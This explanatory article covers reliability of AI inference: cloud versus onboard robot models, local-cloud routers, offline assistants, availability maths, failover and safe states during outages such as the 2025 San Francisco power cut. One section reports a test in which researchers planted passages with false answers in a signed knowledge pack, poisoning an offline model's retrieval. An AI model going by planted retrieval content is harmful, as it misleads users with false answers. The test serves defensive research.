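Robot makers disagree about where the model should run. *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics*, a September 2026 post on Microsoft Research's blog, reports that moving models off the robot can improve task success and efficiency and support more advanced models. Two of its writers also worked on a March study by Pohland and colleagues, which compared onboard computers with a cloud server on several tasks and repeated each task 20 times.

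| Task | Onboard Jetson AGX Orin | Onboard Jetson Thor | A100 in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a map from 30 seconds of video | 383% longer than the A100 | 59% longer than the A100 | Baseline |
| Check whether the lab door is open | 511 seconds | 360 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Turn a corner and avoid a hidden obstacle | 100% success | 100% success | 100% success |
| Pass the tape and put it in a box | 30% success | 80% success | 80% success |

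On the two tasks measured by success rate, the server did no better than the Thor. It did do better than weaker onboard computers, including a Jetson Orin Nano that avoided the obstacle in only 70% of attempts. Compared with the Thor, the server mainly saved time and battery power. Stretch 3, the household robot in the study, has a 216 Wh battery and uses about 30 watts for its sensors and motors. With a 6-watt Raspberry Pi that only relays data, it would run for about six hours.

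*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports a larger speedup, with a nearby server connected over Wi-Fi 7 answering up to about three times faster than a Thor limited to 70 watts, even with small models. Some models are too large for any current robot computer. Nvidia's DreamZero, which predicts video of the scene along with the robot's actions, needs to respond in under a second. Pohland and colleagues measured 19.27 seconds per call on the Thor and 6.22 on a single A100.

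These results depend on a good network. Pohland and colleagues used their own Wi-Fi 6 access point and a private 5G network, and kept the round-trip delay to the A100 below 15 milliseconds in the comparison above. They then slowed the link to a smaller server by a varying delay that averaged 10 milliseconds each way. Success with the tape fell from 80% to 70%, which would be two attempts in 20 and could easily be chance. Success returned to 80% when they switched to the A100. The three cameras also sent about 100 megabits a second, more than many home connections can upload, and compressing the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second reduced success. The link stayed up in all these tests, which changed only its speed or capacity.

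Makers on the other side of the dispute put the whole model on the robot. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches AI hardware, expects small companies to start this way because their first robots do a narrow range of jobs. One of its examples is Sunday, a US start-up that makes the household robot Memo. In Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026), Memo folded laundry in rooms it had not encountered in training. It succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts and took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment.

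In the autumn, Memo robots worked in 20 homes for several weeks. They handled 1,860 garments without a hardware failure, and remote operators stepped in for 0.2% of the working time, according to the Chinese news article *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026).

Sunday's July account specifies neither the computer that ran the model nor the network in the homes, so these figures provide little evidence about connections and can't show that onboard computing made Memo reliable. Pauses also do less harm in laundry, because the shirt stays on the bed if the robot stops for two seconds, whereas a pause during the tape handover can cause the tape to fall on the floor.

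Google DeepMind (2026) also offers a model that runs on the robot, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, and describes it as competitive with larger models on tasks similar to those it was trained on. On less familiar tasks, a robot may still perform worse when it can't reach a larger model.

Whether offloading improves performance depends more on the onboard computer it replaces than on how often the link fails. If an offloaded robot completes 80% of handovers while the link works and none while it is down, it beats a robot with an onboard Orin, which completes 30%, unless the link is down more than 62.5% of the time. It never beats a robot with an onboard Thor, which also completes 80%. However, this comparison counts every failed handover as equally bad, and a robot that freezes near a person can do more harm than one that fumbles the object.

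SemiAnalysis expects the largest developers to combine the two approaches, running heavy reasoning in a data centre and basic control and safety on a small onboard model. During an outage, such a robot could finish its current movement or stop safely, but it would not receive a new plan. This fallback seems like the minimum for a robot that handles fragile things near people.

### Choosing between local, nearby and cloud models

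Language assistants can switch models more easily than robots can, since a question is short and the user can wait. A program called a router decides where each question goes. The router in *SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) chooses among a small local model, several small models on nearby devices and a large model in the cloud.

The router first checks whether the question is risky, for example because it contains personal data or asks for something harmful. Risky questions go to the cloud. For the rest, a small model drafts an answer, and the router estimates how unsure the model was from the probabilities of the words in the draft. If uncertainty is low, the user gets the draft. If it is moderate, the router collects answers from other small models and accepts one with enough support. The hardest questions, and those on which the small models disagree, go to the cloud.

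If the cloud is unavailable, the router returns the best answer it can get locally, though it may refuse a risky question. Dahshan and colleagues didn't test this fallback. All three small models ran on one desktop PC, so the experiment had no wireless links between devices, and it reached the cloud over an ordinary internet connection.

Their results suggest how an outage would affect accuracy. On 40 questions with known answers, the cloud model alone got 19 right, the complete system got 10 and a single small model got 9. The complete system got three of the 20 hard questions right and the small model got none, so the system would probably miss those three without the cloud. The complete system was also slower than the cloud model, averaging 5.08 seconds against 4.47, because it often tried the small models first. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it contained the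 expected wording.

Small models can do much better than this. Hazy Research's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026) reports that for 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning questions, at least one of more than 20 local models answered correctly. The best single model answered 71.3% correctly, up from 23.2% for the best in 2023. The 71.3% figure is the better guide to an outage, because a device rarely has room for 20 models. But some of the tested models use up to 20 billion weights for each token, too many for a small board to run at a useful speed.

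Yuan and colleagues describe two ways to train a router. One is to train a small classifier that reads the question and predicts which model offers the best balance of quality, delay and cost. The other is to train the device's own model to attempt an answer and then decide whether to send the question to the cloud. The second takes longer, but the device already has an answer if the link fails before the cloud returns a better one. Training for both typically rewards good answers and penalises delay and cost. Unless it includes outages, it doesn't reward routing choices that prepare for them.

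A router also has to detect that the link has failed. A phone may show a full Wi-Fi signal while the broadband behind it is down. If the app waits ten seconds for the cloud before it uses the local model, every answer during the outage takes ten seconds longer. It would be better for the app to record the first failure and then use the local model immediately while it checks the link in the background.

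### The connectivity regimes in practice

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis removed the network altogether. Their five regimes, C0 to C4, differ in how updates arrive, what the main security concern is, and how an outage affects the answers.

| Regime | How updates normally arrive | Main security concern |
|---|---|---|
| C0: permanent cloud connection | Continuously, from the provider | Data in transit and trust in the provider |
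| C1: local model with cloud fallback | Frequent synchronisation | Data leaking through the fallback |
| C2: offline, with periodic synchronisation | Scheduled synchronisation | Altered or stale updates |
| C3: controlled updates only | Signed files, over one-way links or approved storage media | The supply chain behind the updates |
| C4: no outside connection | Transfers by hand, checked before use | Insiders and hidden data channels |

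C0 and C1 may have the same internet connection and differ only in where the model runs. A company can therefore move a product from C0 to C1 by adding a local model, without changing the network.

The experiment approximated C4 on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory. The software ran in an isolated part of the operating system where it could connect only to itself, and a test request to the outside failed. Because the network was missing from the start, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a connection drops halfway through an answer.

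The assistant searched 950 stored passages from Wikipedia, gave the best matches to a model and asked it to answer only from them or decline. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, with weights stored at 4 bits, on 300 questions. A hundred had an answer in the passages. Another hundred were on topics the passages covered, but were written so that the relevant passage didn't answer them. The last hundred were about articles missing from the collection.

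| Model and passages supplied | Reply contained the right answer | Reply closely matched the right answer | Median time | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, 3 passages | 27% | 17% | 10 s | 77 J |
| 3 billion, 1 passage | 45% | 19% | 8 s | 62 J |
| 3 billion, 3 passages | 75% | 31% | 22 s | 174 J |
| 3 billion, 5 passages | 52% | 20% | 36 s | 286 J |
| 7 billion, 3 passages | 75% | 74% | 50 s | 399 J |

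The accuracy figures are for the hundred answerable questions. The two larger models included the right answer equally often, but the largest gave shorter answers, with a median of two tokens compared with 12 for the middle model, which explains much of its lead on the closer match. More text didn't always help. With five passages instead of three, the middle model declined more answerable questions and made more mistakes on the rest.

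If the outage is part of a power cut, battery capacity also limits how many questions the device can answer. A 26 Wh battery, the size in one of the small robots that Pohland and colleagues used, would last for about 540 questions with the middle model or 235 with the largest, ignoring the energy the board uses between questions.

### Knowing when not to answer

Someone without a connection can't check a doubtful answer elsewhere, so the assistant should decline questions it can't answer. All three models declined at least 91% of the questions about missing articles. They did worse when the topic was familiar but the relevant passage didn't contain the answer. The smallest model declined 47% of these questions, the middle one 66% and the largest 71%.

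Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added two checks. The first treats a reply as a refusal if it cites a passage but contains no answer. The smallest model gave such replies to 30% of questions. The check reduced the share of its answers that were wrong from 81% to 46% without removing any correct ones.

The second check measures how similar the question is to the best-matching passage, and the system declines to answer if the similarity is too low. An answerable question scored higher than one about a missing article in about 97% of random pairs. When the unanswerable question was on a familiar topic instead, the figure was only 68%, compared with 50% by chance, because a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. For example, a passage about a bridge is similar to the question of who paid for the bridge, even if it doesn't mention money.

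With both checks, the largest model declined to answer 84% of these harder questions. The similarity check also blocked correct answers to 7% of the answerable questions. Of the answers the assistant still gave, 24% were wrong.

The researchers also tried using a small language model to judge whether the passages supported each answer, but it could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Searching the passages for exact matches didn't help either. In 22 of the 23 cases where the largest model wrongly answered a question on a familiar topic, the answer's exact words appeared in the passages. Some of those answers may have been right, because the researchers did not check whether another of the 950 passages contained the answer.

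### Updating a device that is offline

An assistant that loses its connection keeps working, but its information goes out of date. A repair guide may describe last year's pump, or a clinic's assistant may recommend a dose that doctors have since changed. Retraining the model on the device is impractical, so Feretzakis and Papaspyridis update the documents the model searches instead. Each update, which they call a knowledge pack, contains the documents, a search index and a manifest listing a hash of every file.

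The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and the device checks the signature and the hashes before it uses the pack. These checks took about 4.4 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, and loading the pack took another 2.7 seconds. The device took almost 29 minutes to prepare the 950 passages for search, so the publisher should do that work.

A valid signature shows who made a pack, but not whether the pack is current. The researchers tried nine attacks on the update process. Signature and hash checks caught a pack signed with an unknown key, one with an altered passage and one whose index came from a different version. They accepted the other six, which stricter checks then rejected:

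| Pack that the basic checks accepted | Rule that stopped it |
|---|---|
| An older version | The version number must be higher than the installed one |
| The current version, issued again | The version number must be higher than the installed one |
| An expired pack | The expiry date must not have passed |
| A pack made for a different search model | The pack must match the search model on the device |
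| A pack signed with a cancelled key | The key must still be valid |
| A pack signed with a cancelled key but labelled with the current one | The signature must match the key named in the manifest |

The stricter checks added almost no time, but they were easy to get wrong. The researchers' first version accepted the mislabelled pack in the last row because it checked the signature against any trusted key, then checked whether a different key had been cancelled.

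Being offline weakens two of these rules. The expiry rule relies on the device's clock, which may be wrong if the device has no trusted source for the time. A device also can't reject a key that its publisher has cancelled until it receives notice of the cancellation, which may arrive on the same storage card as the next pack. Nor can the device use version numbers to detect that someone is withholding newer packs.

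The planted answers described earlier got past even the strict checks because the pack was signed with the publisher's own key. For each of the 30 target questions, the researchers had added five short passages that repeated the question and gave a false answer. The repetition made these passages look highly relevant, so they took up almost all the space for supporting text. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15, and gave some other answer to one. The similarity check stopped none of the 14 planted answers, and the search for matching words stopped one.

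The publisher therefore has to check the content before signing it, for example by tracing each document to its source and testing the new pack on questions with known answers. If a bad pack gets through, a connected device can receive a correction within minutes, but an offline one will keep giving false answers until someone brings the next update.

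## Reliability calculations, redundancy and failover

A designer choosing between a cloud model, a local model and a combination of the two can estimate how many hours a year each would be out of service. The estimate needs two averages for every part. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long the part runs before it fails. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of service, including any wait for a technician or a replacement. They give the part's availability, the fraction of time it is in service:

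*A* = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

*ResiliNet* (Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses a mean time between failures of 3,521 hours (about five months) and a mean time to repair of 71 hours (about three days) for network machines close to a data centre. The availability of such a machine is therefore 3,521/3,592, or 98.0%. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time between failures would raise this to 99.0%. For a device far from any technician, keeping a spare on site to shorten repairs may be cheaper than making failures rarer.

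The length of each outage matters too, as it did with the household robot's one-second Wi-Fi gaps. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of outages at AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI had 175 disruptions to developers' services that lasted between an hour and a day, totalling 887 hours, and Anthropic had 303, totalling 838 hours. The totals are close, but the average disruption lasted 5.1 hours at OpenAI and 2.8 at Anthropic.

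### Parts in series and in parallel

Parts are in series if the service needs all of them. If they fail independently, the availability of the whole is the product of their availabilities:

*A* = *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ.

Parts are in parallel if any one of them is enough. The service then stops only when all of them are down at once, which happens for a fraction (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)…(1 − *A*ₙ) of the time, so

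*A* = 1 − (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)…(1 − *A*ₙ).

Suppose a device is available 99.9% of the time, its network link 99% and a cloud model 99.9%. A cloud-only design needs all three, so its availability is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.8%. It is down for about 105 hours a year.

If the device also carries a small local model, the service stops only when the device itself does, for about 9 hours a year. For another 96 hours, the device works but can't reach the cloud, and the user gets the local model's weaker answers. To account for that, suppose the main model succeeds at 95% of tasks and the fallback at 75%. The share of all tasks that succeed is then

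0.988 × 0.95 + 0.011 × 0.75 = 0.947.

| Design | Main model in use | Only the local model in use | No service | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 8,655 hours a year | – | 105 hours | 93.9% |
| Cloud with local fallback | 8,655 hours | 96 hours | 9 hours | 94.7% |
| Local only | – | 8,751 hours | 9 hours | 74.9% |

The fallback adds only 0.8 percentage points in the last column, but it removes over 90% of the hours without service. The reduction in hours matters more if a total stop is much worse than a poor answer, as it is for a robot holding a glass. The last column also assumes that tasks arrive evenly through the year. If people mostly use the robot in the evening, when the Wi-Fi is busiest, more tasks will fail than that column shows.

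The local-only design does not depend on the network, but it always uses a weaker model. At these success rates, it would outperform the cloud-only design only if the combined availability of the link and the cloud were below 79%.

The link causes most of the 105 hours, so money is better spent on the link than on the cloud service. Adding a second, independent link with the same 99% availability would cut the total to about 18 hours, while a perfect cloud service would cut it only to about 96.

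Published figures for cloud models fall on both sides of the assumed 99.9%. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its programming interfaces and 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for the Claude interface over the 90 days to 26 August. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives about 99.05% for the same interface over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. At 99.05%, the cloud-only design would be down for about 179 hours a year, while the design with a fallback would still be down for 9 hours.

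OpenAI warns that its figures are averages across all customers and models, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. This probably explains much of the difference between the 99.99% it reports and the 887 hours in Wu's registry, which amount to more than 5% of the period. The registry can include disruptions that affect only some models or customers.

### When one cause stops several parts

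Both rules assume that parts fail independently, but parts that share a power supply can fail together. Suppose the device is a voice assistant that, like the Wi-Fi router, plugs into the mains. The device's 99.9% came from tests with steady power. Suppose also that 20 of the link's 88 hours of downtime a year come from power cuts in the home.

The cloud-only design has the same downtime as before, because the link was already down during those 20 hours. But the local model also needs power, so the design with a fallback is now down for about 29 hours a year instead of 9, and the fallback covers 76 hours of network trouble instead of 96. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause.

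Identical copies are especially prone to failing together from a shared cause. Under the parallel rule, two home servers with 99% availability each would be down at the same time for only 53 minutes a year. If a fifth of each server's downtime (the beta factor) comes from a shared power supply, they would be down together for about 18 hours. A third server on the same supply would reduce that by only about half an hour, but a battery would help for as long as its charge lasted.

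Cloud services can also fail from a shared cause. In Wu's registry, 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause began at another cloud company that the AI provider relied on. The sample is small, because 95% of the providers' status reports give no cause. Notebookcheck describes a day when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had incidents. Such incidents may have separate causes, but a designer who uses one provider as the backup for another should find out which suppliers the two share.

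### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic way to look for weak points before anything breaks. A team lists each part, the ways it can fail, what each failure does to the whole system and how anyone would notice. In a common version, the team scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to work on first. Here is a short analysis, with invented scores, of the household robot carrying a glass while its model runs on a home server.

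| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera connector loses contact | The model acts on an old image | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 | Reject images with old timestamps |
| Bit flips in a stored weight | The gripper closes in the wrong place | 7 | 2 | 9 | 126 | Run a test prompt between tasks |
| Wi-Fi drops for two seconds | The arm runs out of stored actions | 5 | 8 | 2 | 80 | Add a small onboard model |
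| Robot's battery runs flat | The arm goes limp and drops the glass | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 | Return to the dock with charge to spare |
| Mains power fails | The server and router both stop | 5 | 3 | 1 | 15 | Add a small onboard model |

The connector ranks first, although a team worried about networks might have overlooked it. Ranking by the product can also understate a severe failure. A flat battery has the most severe effect in the table but ranks fourth because it is fairly rare and easy to detect. Teams therefore often review every severe failure, whatever its product.

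Realistic frequency scores require records of past failures. For cloud models, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. People who classified the incidents separately mostly agreed (kappa of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). A robot maker would need similar records from its own repairs.

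FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. The last row covers two machines only because someone knew they share a mains supply. The table also can't include failures that nobody thought of.

### Targets, heartbeats, retries and rehearsals

Four common practices help engineers find out how a running system behaves when parts of it fail.

A service target defines good service and how much of it users should get, such as a reply within two seconds for 99.9% of requests over 30 days. If requests arrive evenly, the remaining 0.1% equals 43 minutes of complete outage. The team can compare this allowance with actual failures to decide whether to risk an update or work on reliability first. A system with a fallback needs separate targets for full and reduced service, like the two thresholds for the household robot.

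A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the messages stop, the machine or its link has failed, but the receiver can't tell which. Like a watchdog timer, a heartbeat doesn't detect wrong answers.

The hard part of failover is deciding how long to wait before treating a silent machine as failed. Suppose a machine sends 20 heartbeat messages a second over a Wi-Fi link that loses 5% of them at random. If two missing heartbeats in a row count as a failure, a false alarm will occur about every 21 seconds. Waiting for five in a row takes a quarter of a second and reduces this to about one false alarm every two days. Real wireless links often lose several messages in a burst, so designers have to set a longer wait.

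A device can retry a failed request to find out whether the fault is temporary. It might wait one second after the first failure, then two, four and eight, up to some limit. It should also add a random amount to each delay, because many devices may lose the same server at once. If 10,000 devices all retry every second, the server receives 10,000 requests a second while it restarts. If each device instead retries once at a random moment within 64 seconds, the server receives about 156 a second.

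In a rehearsed outage, engineers disconnect something on purpose and watch what happens. The first rehearsal should take place when the robot isn't holding anything. Unplugging the household's router might reveal that a supposedly local speech recogniser checks its licence online, or that the fallback model no longer fits in memory after an update.

Real outages can reveal dependencies too. Wu compared disruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic with the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to an estimated 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). Across outages at all the AI providers studied, programs already in use made arbitrage trades at 99% of their usual rate. The traders apparently needed AI to write their programs but not to run them, so the cloud model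 was not in series with their trading.

### FailLite: smaller models on standby

Failover means switching work automatically from a failed component to a working one. Edge servers rarely have room for a full backup copy of every model, so Hanafy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure-Resilient ML Inference at the Edge through Graceful Service Degradation*, suggested accepting lower accuracy, slower answers or fewer camera frames after a failure. In their simulation of ten small Jetson Nano computers, full copies could protect only 10 applications, while smaller models protected up to 17 with little loss of accuracy. In another example, a busy server could not take over a second image classifier at 24 frames a second but could at 10. The researchers also warned that lower accuracy could be life-threatening in a self-driving car.

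*FailLite* (Wu, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) implements smaller standbys in a working system. It relies on many models being available in several sizes. In the paper's comparison, the smallest ConvNeXt image classifier uses about a fifth of the memory of the large one and is only 1.89% less accurate.

A standby can be warm, meaning loaded in memory but idle, or cold, meaning stored on disk. The operator marks some applications as critical, and FailLite keeps a warm standby for each of them. It chooses the standbys' sizes and locations by multiplying each one's accuracy by the number of requests its application receives, and making the total as large as possible. The choice must meet these conditions:

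- Each server has enough free memory and computing capacity for its standbys.
- A set share of the free capacity stays empty for other applications.
- No standby is on the same server as the model it replaces.
- Each critical application has exactly one standby.
- Each standby can answer within the application's time limit.

The other applications have only cold standbys. When a server fails, FailLite compares the free capacity with what full-size replacements would need. If only half that capacity is free, it looks for versions about half the full size. It places each on the server with the most free memory, choosing a smaller version if necessary and a larger one if space remains.

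Large models load slowly, so FailLite first loads the smallest version and then replaces it with the chosen one. In a test with one ConvNeXt application, a warm standby took over in 9 milliseconds. A cold standby took 441 milliseconds with a small model and 2,105 with a large one. FailLite restored service in 536 milliseconds by loading the small model first, then switched to the large one.

The main test used six servers, each with a 16 GB Nvidia A2 graphics card, to represent three sites with two servers each. A seventh server acted as the controller. The servers ran 46 applications from five families of image classifiers, and half the applications counted as critical. Each server sent a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds, and two missed heartbeats triggered failover. The researchers stopped the software on one server at a time, over six runs.

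FailLite recovered every affected application, in 175.5 milliseconds on average, and lost 0.6% of accuracy. Warm full-size copies recovered only 85.9% of the applications because there wasn't room for the rest, and cold full-size copies recovered 94%. Using warm full-size copies for critical applications and cold ones for the rest took twice as long to recover as FailLite on average.

In simulations with 100 servers and 640 applications, FailLite still recovered every application when only 10% of capacity was free, but the loss of accuracy rose to 4.52%. Wu and colleagues also simulated the loss of whole sites, a typical common-cause failure at the edge, and required each warm standby to be at a different site from its main model. FailLite recovered every application until half of the ten sites had failed.

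The 175.5 milliseconds exclude the time to detect the failure, which was typically another 65 milliseconds. The accuracy loss is an average, so a single application may lose far more. The placement calculation alone can take up to 4 seconds in a system with 1,000 servers. The models were small by current standards. If loading time grows in proportion to size, the 3.3 GB language model from the offline assistant would take around 9 seconds to load from disk on these servers, so a critical language assistant would need a warm standby.

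### Practical obstacles to failover

FailLite's servers had a fast wired network. In a 2025 paper on practical obstacles, Gudipaty and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FailLite, tried failover on Jetson boards with Wi-Fi. They sent heartbeats every 50 milliseconds but waited longer before declaring a failure, because the network was unreliable. Detection took 1.5 seconds on average, while switching to a warm standby took 3 milliseconds. Detection therefore accounted for more than 99% of the interruption, and a faster standby would have made almost no difference.

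A detection time of 1.5 seconds is too long for the robot arm that stores half a second of actions, because the arm would run out of actions about a second before the controller detected the failure. It is better for the robot to monitor its own store and start its fallback when the store runs low, whatever the reason.

A standby also slows other applications on the same board. When one object detector failed over to a board that was already running another, its computing time rose by 17.2% and the other detector's by 9.8%. With a smaller standby, the failed-over application ran 11.8% faster than before the failure, but the other application still slowed by 8%. A safety margin for timing therefore also has to cover applications that haven't failed.

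Gudipaty and colleagues list further obstacles that earlier designs mostly ignored. A false alarm can trigger a needless switch. The right standby may not be stored nearby, in which case a server has to fetch it from the cloud, possibly over the link that has just failed. Recovery can also overload the surviving servers and cause more failures. Finally, most designs rely on one controller, which can fail like any other edge machine. If every failover depends on a controller with 99% availability, the system would have no automatic recovery for about 88 hours a year.

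### Networks trained to survive missing machines

FailLite keeps each model in one piece. A model split across two machines needs both to run, so the machines are in series. Wu and colleagues compared FailLite with a network split across two servers that could give a rough answer from its first half alone. The split network recovered only half of the applications, because it could not answer if the server with the first half failed. It was also 5.3 times slower in normal use, but FailLite needed 1.2 to 1.8 times as much memory.

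Yousefpour, Devic and colleagues (2019), in *Guardians of the Deep Fog*, tried to make split networks survive such losses by adding connections that bypass one machine and carry data straight to the next. They measured success by the average accuracy across all combinations of failed machines, weighted by the probability of each combination. The same calculation gave the 94.7% for the cloud model with a local fallback.

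A network trained without machine failures performs poorly when a machine later fails. The 2020 follow-up, *ResiliNet*, therefore uses a technique called failout, which occasionally switches off all the layers on a randomly chosen machine during training so that the network learns to use what comes through the bypass. One test used readings from body sensors to recognise 12 activities, such as sitting and running. The network's layers were spread over four machines, from machine 1, nearest the sensors, to machine 4, which was in the cloud and never failed.

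| Failed machines | Assumed probability | No protection | Bypasses only | Bypasses and failout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.43% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 7.01% | 8.0% | 64.4% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 3.64% | 8.0% | 22.5% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 0.88% | 8.1% | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.32% | 7.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Average over all combinations | | 86.6% | 92.2% | 97.0% |

The last three columns give accuracy; random guessing would achieve 8%. Failout barely reduced accuracy when every machine worked and raised it substantially when one failed. It helped less consistently with images. In an image classifier spread over three machines, accuracy after the second machine failed was 59.2% with failout and 62.8% with bypasses alone.

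Every version fails when two neighbouring machines are lost, because each bypass skips only one. The test assumes that machines fail independently, which gives this event a low probability. If machines 1 and 2 shared a power supply, they could fail together much more often, and the average of 97.0% would be too high.

Later work has mostly looked for ways to use the surviving machines better:

- *MEL* (2025) trains several small backup models together, so that they improve one another's answers when all are available and still work alone. The set is 40% of the size of the original model and performs about as well. After failures, it keeps 95.6% of that accuracy.
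- *SlimEdge* (2025) adjusts the size of the model on each device. In a simulation with 4 of 12 devices offline, it met an accuracy target of 82.65%, compared with a target of 86.33% when all 12 were working.
- Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, spread a language model over devices with an unreliable network and give the less important groups of neurons to the least stable devices. The others then don't have to wait as long for late data.
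- Jenhani, Razmi and Jukan (2026), in *Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems*, leave the model unchanged. When a device goes silent, a server sends a copy of its part of the model to a surviving device with enough memory.

In a network of 15 small devices, the last method chose locations that gave a modelled delay per answer 18.3% lower than random choices did. This figure applies after the network has recovered and excludes the time needed to detect the failure and send the copy, which may matter more to a user.

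Failout requires the developer to retrain the network with its bypasses in place, which would be expensive for a foundation model. Adding a separate standby will usually be easier for a robot maker who downloads finished weights.

### A fallback that needs no model

Even a standby model can fail to load or give an unusable answer, so some designs use a fixed rule as the last fallback. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes adding a language model to an Android word-guessing game that runs entirely on the phone. At first, the model chose a word, its category and its difficulty, and wrote five hints. After five days of development, the model only wrote three hints for a word taken from a fixed list.

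The series rule helps explain the change. In Oliveira's example, if each item in the model's answer has an independent 85% chance of being correct, an answer with seven items is entirely correct only 32% of the time. With two items, the figure is 72%.

Oliveira also tried retries. When the model returned a word of the wrong length, the game sent back an error message explaining the problem and requested another word. This seemed to work better than repeating the original request, because a model that can't count letters doesn't improve with waiting. After several improvements to the instructions, about 10% to 15% of words still had the wrong length. The fixed list eliminated that error.

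If the model fails to produce usable hints, the game fills in a template. The player learns that the word is something people know, that it can be found in everyday life, and how many letters it has. These hints are dull, but they need no model, no network and almost no memory, so they are available whenever the game is running.

The error rates are one developer's observations of one game, not results from a controlled experiment. The design also suits a word game better than a robot. A vague hint does no harm, but a robot whose model becomes unavailable needs a fixed response that is safe in its current situation.

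## Safe states, remote help and safety filters during an outage

A safe state is a condition with an acceptably low risk of harm that a system can enter after a failure. Many machines can reach one just by stopping, but others have to keep working for a while after the failure to get there.

### When stopping is safe

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop, but how it stops matters. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power immediately, braking and then cutting the power, and braking with the power left on. A household robot holding a glass should keep the power on, because a gripper without power may let go.

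A taxi can stop safely at the kerb but not in the middle of a junction, where another car may hit it or it may block an ambulance. A multirotor drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so the safe state for both is on the ground, away from people.

The safe state for a medical assistant depends on what the patient or nurse can do without it. If a clinic's chatbot declines to suggest a dose, a nurse can look it up in a printed guide, if one is available and there is time. An insulin pump that adjusts doses automatically can't just stop, because its user still needs insulin. Such pumps typically return to a preset rate when they lose the signal from the glucose sensor.

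A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when it fails, even though its service ends. A fail-operational system keeps its essential functions going after a failure, at least until it can reach a safe state. A driverless taxi in the fast lane has to be fail-operational for perhaps a minute, with enough steering, braking and vision to reach the hard shoulder. That usually requires duplicates of those parts.

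For automated vehicles, the standard SAE J3016 calls the safe state a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 4, where nobody has to be ready to take over, the car must reach this condition by itself. The standard allows anything from stopping in the current lane to driving back to the depot. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the concept needs a minimum requirement. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to take over on request.

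Before take-off, drone operators store a lost-link procedure on board, which the drone follows if its radio link to the pilot fails. The open-source autopilot PX4, for example, lets the operator choose between holding position, returning to the take-off point and landing. Larger unmanned aircraft can broadcast the transponder code 7400 to alert US air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost the link. The procedure is part of the flight plan, so controllers can predict where the aircraft will go and keep others away from it.

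These procedures need little more than the drone's position, height and remaining charge. A household robot that has to put down a glass must find a clear surface, perhaps without the model it normally uses to recognise one. No published study appears to have measured how reliably a VLA, or a smaller substitute on the robot, reaches a safe state after losing its network connection.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

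On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis spent some time in the affected area, according to the company's answers to the state regulator in January (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software can't establish that crossing is safe, the car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for a reply. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant sends advice but doesn't drive the car, which then normally proceeds on its own.

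The timeline below combines Waymo's answers with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
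| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings are losing power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

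Suspending the service did not put the fleet in a safe state, because the cars still had to get off the road. Tow-truck operators told Axios they had been removing Waymo cars for hours.

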